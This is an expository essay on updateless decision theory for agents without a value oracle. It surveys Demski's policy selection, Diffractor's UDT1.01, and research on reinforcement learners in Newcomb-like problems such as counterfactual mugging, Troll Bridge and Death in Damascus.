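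## What can stand in for the oracle

In every problem so far, the agent learned V(π) exactly and without delay. An agent without an oracle has to estimate V(π) by calculation or experiment, which takes time, and it learns something from each estimate. An updateless agent wants to fix its policy before it learns anything, but it has to learn a lot to find a good one.

### Estimates are observations too

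In *UDT1.01*, a series of forum posts on updateless decision theory for agents with limited computing power, Diffractor (2024) counts any data that affects what the agent does as an observation. An observation is *plannable* if the agent could decide in advance how to respond to it, and *unplanned* if the agent couldn't, or didn't. In counterfactual mugging, the result of the coin toss is plannable, because the policy has an entry for it. If the agent has to calculate that paying is worth 45 dollars, that figure is an unplanned observation. A different figure might have led to a different action, but the policy has no entry for what to do if paying turns out to be worth 45 dollars.

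Adding such entries greatly increases the number of policies and still leaves some observations without entries. With three actions to take, there are seven histories and 128 policies. If the agent also makes a calculation with two possible results before each action, a policy needs 2 + 8 + 32 = 42 entries, and there are 2⁴² policies, or about 4.4 trillion. The agent has to estimate the values of these policies to choose among them, and those estimates are new observations for which even the longer policies have no entries. Diffractor concludes that nobody can plan a response to everything, because making a good plan requires data about how plans turn out.

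UDT 1.1 avoids this only because whoever states the decision problem puts the data into it at the start. Diffractor would have the agent learn what kind of environment it is in and then use that knowledge to plan as an updateless agent would. The agent should at least do no worse than a fixed plan that ignores all unplanned observations, because otherwise it would have reason to regret its ability to think.

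Economists have studied a related problem. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* (Hammond, 2025) considers decision trees that grow over time in ways the decision-maker can't fully model beforehand. Diffractor's problem arises even if the tree never grows, because calculating the value of a familiar branch is enough to produce an observation the agent hadn't planned for.

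### Choosing a policy early

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski (2017) proposes that an agent choose its policy while it still knows little, and that the policy be able to use what the agent learns later. The agent's beliefs come from a *logical inductor*, a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it calculates.

A logical inductor treats probabilities as market prices. A share in a statement pays a dollar if the statement is true, and simple programs called traders buy and sell these shares. *Logical Induction* requires that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For example, suppose the inductor kept charging 20 cents for shares in "this digit of π is a 7", for digits it couldn't yet calculate. A trader could sell one share for each digit and gain an average of about 10 cents per share,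 so the price has to approach 10 cents. An inductor also learns patterns before it can check every case, such as that a certain program's outputs always fall within a certain range.

Let Pₙ be the inductor's probabilities after n steps, and let f(n) be much smaller than n, such as log n. The agent chooses as follows.

1. Run the inductor for f(n) steps.
2. Take a set of programs that each turn the later probabilities Pₙ into an action. Estimate the expected utility of using each program, and pick the best.
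3. Run the inductor for n steps, and give Pₙ to the chosen program.
4. Take the action that the program returns.

On rare occasions the agent picks a program at random instead, which provides evidence about programs it would otherwise never use.

The agent can now plan for the results of its later calculations, because the program it chooses is a rule for responding to them. It still has no plan for what the inductor learns in its first f(n) steps.

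In the version of counterfactual mugging that uses a digit instead of a coin, the agent pays if the digit can't be calculated in f(n) steps. Suppose that n is about a million and the inductor needs 500 steps to find the digit. If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, the agent chooses its policy after about 20 steps, while odd and even still seem equally likely, so it chooses to pay. If f(n) is the square root of n, it chooses after about 1,000 steps. By then it knows that the digit is odd, so it chooses to refuse.

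Policy selection also handles a version of Newcomb's problem called *agent simulates predictor*, in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. Such an agent can run the predictor's calculation to find out whether the closed box is full. Either way, taking both boxes is then worth 1,000 dollars more. But even a weak predictor can foresee that the agent will take both boxes, so it leaves the closed box empty. The agent wins 1,000 dollars, while a less capable agent that always took only the closed box would win a million.

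Under policy selection, the agent decides how it will use its knowledge before it calculates the predictor's output. If the predictor can run for 500 steps and the agent chooses its policy after 20, the predictor can reproduce the choice and respond to it. The agent then does best by predictably taking only the closed box. If the predictor fills that box whenever it is at least 95 per cent sure that the agent will take only the closed box, the agent can do slightly better by taking both boxes just under 5 per cent of the time, which adds about 50 dollars on average.

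The agent may even need to be unaware that it exists. In another of Demski's examples, someone examines an agent's code and runs it only if it would plant flowers. The agent dislikes planting flowers but would rather do so than never exist. Once it knows that it exists, it has no reason to plant them. It chooses to plant flowers only if f(n) is small enough, and its initial beliefs sparse enough, that it can't yet tell whether anyone has run it.

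### How early to choose

The method requires f(n) to be large enough for the inductor's beliefs to be sensible, but small enough that the inductor hasn't yet learned the facts the agent should ignore. Demski offers no rule for finding such a function and calls the method a dirty trick. A slower-growing f lets the agent pay Omega for easier digits, but makes it take longer to reach reasonable policies. Demski considers this a real trade-off, since an agent that acts as though an easy digit might have been different has to take stranger possibilities seriously.

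A reader, Richard Ngo, suggested adding another level, at which the beliefs after f(f(n)) steps decide how to use the beliefs after f(n) steps. Martín Soto, who had tried such arrangements, replied that each extra level protects better against learning too much but also gives more power to a very early and badly informed state. He thinks the problem has no general solution, because an agent can know which information to ignore only if it has already thought about that information or was lucky in its prior. Soto therefore thinks that researchers have to study the beliefs people actually start with and the problems they face.

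Policy selection fails on some problems whatever f is. In *Troll Bridge*, the agent gets 5 for staying where it is and 10 for crossing a bridge, but if it crosses as one of its random experiments, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets nothing. The best policy is to cross deliberately. Suppose the agent had a proof that crossing yields 0. It would then cross only as an experiment, so crossing would yield 0. The agent can follow this reasoning, so it can prove that if "crossing yields 0" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, the agent can then prove that crossing yields 0, so it stops crossing and gets 5.

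A smaller f only delays the discovery of this proof. Demski hadn't checked the argument in detail, and the researcher Paul Christiano doubted in the comments that it works. If the argument does work, policy selection can fail even when the agent starts with good beliefs. A value oracle would return 10 for crossing deliberately, because it evaluates a policy from the description of the environment and not from what the agent can prove about itself.

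Like the value oracle, policy selection can compare whole policies as judged before the relevant facts are known. But it doesn't give exact answers, and it drops the idea that each question has one right answer. In its early state, when it knows little, the agent can treat its own policy as undecided and estimate what each policy would yield. These estimates change with each step of the inductor, and Demski doesn't think any step gives the correct ones.

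### Small improvements at each history

Diffractor's algorithm, UDT1.01, chooses an action at each history instead of choosing a complete policy at the start. It estimates how doing slightly more of each action at that history would change expected utility, and takes the action with the best effect. According to the series index, the full algorithm will appear in the eighth of ten parts, but the index lists only the first five, which describe the approach and Diffractor's claims about it.

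The effect of an action can depend on what the agent does at every other history, which makes an unrestricted environment very long to describe. The description must give the chance of the next observation for every combination of a history and a policy. With two actions and two observations at each step, that takes 7 × 128 = 896 numbers when n = 3 and about 9 × 10³¹⁰ when n = 10.

Diffractor therefore assumes that the environment is *locally affine*. This means that the chance of the next observation after any history h is a constant plus one term for each history h′ at which the agent acts:

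e(o | h, π) = c + Σ m(h′) × p(h′)

Here p(h′) is the probability that the policy takes the first of the two actions at h′, and m(h′) is the influence of that action on what happens at h. The influence doesn't depend on the rest of the policy. A description now takes 7 × 8 = 56 numbers when n = 3 and 1,023 × 1,024, or about a million, when n = 10.

The assumption also rules out the environment that rewards only one complete plan. A probability must lie between 0 and 1, so the influences on any one observation, ignoring their signs, can add up to at most 1. Suppose an agent wins only if it takes the right action at all seven histories. If it is already following the winning plan, changing any one action reduces its chance of winning from 1 to 0, so the seven influences add up to 7. In such an environment, an agent might follow a bad plan forever because, at every history, a single departure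 from it would seem to risk ruining everything.

The separate version of counterfactual mugging is locally affine. In it, Omega rewards the agent on each side of the coin for being willing to pay on the other. In the joint version, the chance of a reward is the probability of paying on heads multiplied by the probability of paying on tails, so the problem is not locally affine. Diffractor approximates such cases, much as a straight line can approximate a curve near a chosen point. The agent guesses how it behaves at each history and estimates the effects of small changes to that behavior.

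In the joint version, if the agent expects to pay with probability q on each side, increasing either probability changes V at a rate of 100q − 5. An agent that expects to pay half of the time therefore pays and gets 90, while one that expects to pay 2 per cent of the time refuses and gets 0. Both expectations are self-confirming. Diffractor hopes that searches of this kind seldom get stuck when there are very many actions to adjust, as often happens in practice, but doesn't show this.

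Expected utility may not be a simple sum even when the environment is locally affine. In Diffractor's *surprise game*, the agent can accept 0.5 or fight a monster, which yields 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is ready. The monster is ready with probability p, which is also the probability that the agent fights. The agent's expected utility is

V(p) = 0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p²

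The best value of p is ¼, which gives 0.5625. At any p, fighting slightly more often changes V at a rate of 0.5 − 2p. The algorithm fights if it expects to fight less than a quarter of the time and otherwise takes the safe 0.5. An algorithm that predicts its own behaviour well couldn't keep expecting to fight a tenth of the time, because it would then always fight. Its prediction has to stay close to ¼, and it has to fight about a quarter of the time.

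Diffractor claims that UDT1.01 is optimal for small changes like these. Whatever method an agent uses to decide what to do with unplanned observations, it could replace that method with another at some history a small fraction of the time. By the agent's own estimates, no replacement does better than UDT1.01. This is weaker than finding the policy with the highest V(π), as the joint version shows, and the estimates may be wrong. The result also relies on assumptions that Diffractor calls worryingly strong.

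### Whose estimates to use

If the oracle supplies the environment's description, the agent never has to work out which of its past or future selves understands the environment best. Without the oracle, the agent's estimates of its own influence change as it learns, and it may learn different things in different histories. Versions of the agent in different histories may then work against one another.

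Diffractor's agent uses different estimates for different kinds of effects of an action. For ordinary effects on the future, it uses its current estimates. If a predictor's response to the action has already affected the past, as in XOR blackmail, the agent uses the estimates it held before that effect. For effects on histories that didn't occur, it uses the estimates it held just before it learned which history had occurred. It doesn't use estimates from the histories that didn't occur because it may be unable to work out what it would have believed if, for example, a digit of π had been different. A final term corrects for mistakes that the earlier agent expected its later self to make.

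In counterfactual mugging, the agent that sees tails weighs the loss of 10 dollars, using its current estimate, against the 100 dollars it would have received on heads. It pays because heads seemed as likely as tails just before the toss. These earlier estimates don't completely determine its choice. If it learned after the toss that paying would cost 150 dollars instead of 10, it would refuse.

The method also relies on an assumption we can call the *deferral assumption*. For every action A, the utility the agent expects from committing to A now must not exceed the utility it expects its later self to assign to A if it waits. Since the later self will choose whichever action then looks best, waiting can't reduce expected utility. For example, suppose B is certain to yield 4 and A will yield 10 or 0 with equal probability. If the agent chooses now, it takes A and expects 5. If it can first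 find out what A will yield, it expects ½ × 10 + ½ × 4 = 7.

The assumption fails against an opponent that can see a commitment made now but can't predict the agent's later reasoning. In Newcomb's problem with a weak predictor, visibly committing to take only the closed box might be worth a million dollars. If the agent waits, the predictor may leave the box empty, and taking only that box then gets the agent nothing. Commitment races arise from the same advantage of committing early. The assumption also fails if the agent can tell that its later estimates will be wrong in a particular direction. An agent that waits is leaving the choice to another decision-maker, and Demski and colleagues face a similar difficulty in their work on successors.

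Diffractor couldn't use a logical inductor directly as the source of estimates for UDT1.01, though it seems the obvious choice. A trader can look at the price of any statement before betting on another, so the inductor has to calculate all its prices together. The number of statements it covers grows only moderately with the number of steps, while the number of histories grows exponentially. UDT1.01 needs something more like an oracle, which it can query about one history without computing beliefs about all the others. Diffractor worked on inductors that can be queried this way, and considered this an important step but not enough to make them work with UDT1.01.

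The agent can get by with fewer estimates by tracking only how its actions at each history affect its own expected utility. It might learn that keeping secrets usually benefits it without working out in which situations it benefits. This takes roughly one number for each history-action pair, or about 2,000 when n = 10.

UDT1.01 still judges an action updatelessly, including its effects on histories that didn't occur. But the agent can no longer compare distant policies, which is how a value oracle would have found the policy worth 90 in the joint version.

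### Learning from trials

An agent could also learn by trying actions and recording the results, without any description of the environment. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can go wrong when the environment responds to the policy. Suppose a self-driving car chooses at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so they treat it the same way every day, and the trial may favour careful driving. But if the car were always careful and other drivers knew it, they might cut in front of it more often. The trial compared two actions under a mixed policy, so it didn't measure the results of always driving carefully.

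Bell and colleagues study *value-based reinforcement learning*, in which an agent keeps an estimate of the future reward from each action in each situation. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries others. They apply this method to a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor knows the probability p that the agent will take only the closed box. The closed box contains 10 with probability p and is otherwise empty, and the other box always contains 5.

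| p | Average reward from the closed box alone | Average reward from both boxes | V(p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| ½ | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

Whatever p is, the program finds that taking both boxes yields 5 more, so it takes both more often. This lowers p, which lowers the average reward from each action. The program can settle only at p = 0, where it gets 5. The whole policy is worth p × 10p + (1 − p)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p. An agent with a value oracle could ask about p = 0 and p = 1, learn that they are worth 5 and 10, and take only the closed box.

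A policy is *ratifiable* if every action it takes has the highest expected reward, given that the agent is following that policy. Bell and colleagues prove that a value-based learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy, provided that it comes to choose the actions it estimates to be best and that its estimates become accurate if its policy settles. If it estimated that another action was better, it would move towards that action, so its policy wouldn't have settled. A weaker result holds for learners that stop exploring. The actions they still take must be equally good, but an action they no longer try may be better.

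The loss can be large. In another of their examples, action A has an average reward of 1 − 100(p − ½)² and action B has one of −100(p − ½)², where p is the probability of taking A. A's average reward is always 1 higher than B's, so the only policy that a learner that keeps exploring can settle on is always taking A. The table compares the ratifiable policy with the best policy in this problem and three others. The surprise game is Diffractor's, but the theorem covers it too.

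| Problem | Ratifiable policy | V(π) | Best policy | V(π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | 5 | Take the closed box alone | 10 |
| A always better by 1 | Always A | −24 | A with probability 0.505 | 0.5025 |
| Surprise game | Fight with probability ½ | 0.5 | Fight with probability ¼ | 0.5625 |
| Death in Damascus | Each city with probability ½ | 5 | Each city with probability ½ | 5 |

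In *Death in Damascus*, a traveller chooses between staying in Damascus and fleeing to Aleppo. Death goes to each city with the same probability that the traveller's policy gives it. The traveller gets 0 for meeting Death and 10 for avoiding him. The ratifiable policy, which chooses each city half the time, is also the best one. A common kind of learner can't settle on it, because it takes the action with the highest estimated value nearly all the time. While the learner mostly stays in Damascus, Death is usually there too, so the learner's rare trips to Aleppo usually avoid him. The learner comes to prefer Aleppo, Death then usually goes there too, and eventually the learner switches back to Damascus.

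Some learners give similar probabilities to actions with similar estimates, so they can choose evenly. In simulations of this problem with slightly different payoffs, such learners reliably found the best policy if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues construct a three-action problem in which these learners almost surely never settle. Its only ratifiable policy takes each action a third of the time, and when a learner departs slightly from it, what the learner observes tends to push it further away. Simulated learners also kept moving from one action to another in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that copies their probabilities, with 1 for a win and −10 for a loss. Bell and colleagues suspect no such learner can settle in this game, but they haven't proved it.

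### Predictors and repeated trials

Reinforcement learning doesn't always lead to taking both boxes. In the comments on Finnveden (2019), *Formalising decision theory is hard*, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the theory of learning agents, argues that any reinforcement learner that faces Newcomb's problem repeatedly will come to take one box, because that earns more money. She assumes the predictor foresees each choice. In Bell and colleagues' version, the predictor has only the probability of each choice, so it can't foresee when the learner will try one box as an experiment.

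In the same discussion, Demski raised the case of a predictor weaker than the agent. Kosoy answered that if the predictor learns from the agent's past choices, the agent will discover that taking only one box for long enough makes the predictor fill it. If the predictor only reads the agent's code, the agent will end up taking both boxes. Demski objected that an agent might care too little about later rounds to give up the extra money now, even though it would have done better in the first round by being predictable. Kosoy replied that an agent that values the present so highly should take both boxes when the predictor learns only from past choices. She also doubted that problems with a predictor that reads code are fair.

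Counterfactual mugging is harder to learn from experience, because the reward on heads depends on what the agent would have done on tails. Kosoy suggested letting the agent make commitments that Omega can see, so that the agent could compare the results of committing to pay with the results of not committing. Demski worried that the agent might make a foolish commitment before it had learned enough and never recover. Kosoy replied that commitments should expire after a limited time.

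Value-based learning doesn't need a formula for the environment or a prior that describes Omega. If the policy settles, the learner's estimates can become as accurate as an oracle's answers. But each estimate gives the reward of an action under the current policy, while V(π) gives the reward of changing the policy itself.

### Learning the value of whole policies

Bell and colleagues point out that a learner could instead estimate expected reward as a function of the policy. In principle this avoids the failures they describe, though they say its practicality remains to be seen. In their version of Newcomb's problem, trials with p = 0 and p = ½ would give average rewards of about 5 and 7.5. If the learner assumed that expected reward is linear in p, it would predict 10 for p = 1 before trying it.

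This comes closest to learning a value oracle, but it takes many trials. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the typical error in a policy's average reward falls to 0.01 or less after 2,500 trials. Testing all 128 policies for seven histories would then take 320,000 trials. Other agents also need time to notice each new policy, or the learner will measure their response to its previous behaviour, as in the trial of careful driving.

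To do better than testing every policy, the learner has to use the policies it has tried to predict the value of those it hasn't. This works in Newcomb's problem because V changes steadily with p, but not in the environment that rewards only one complete plan.
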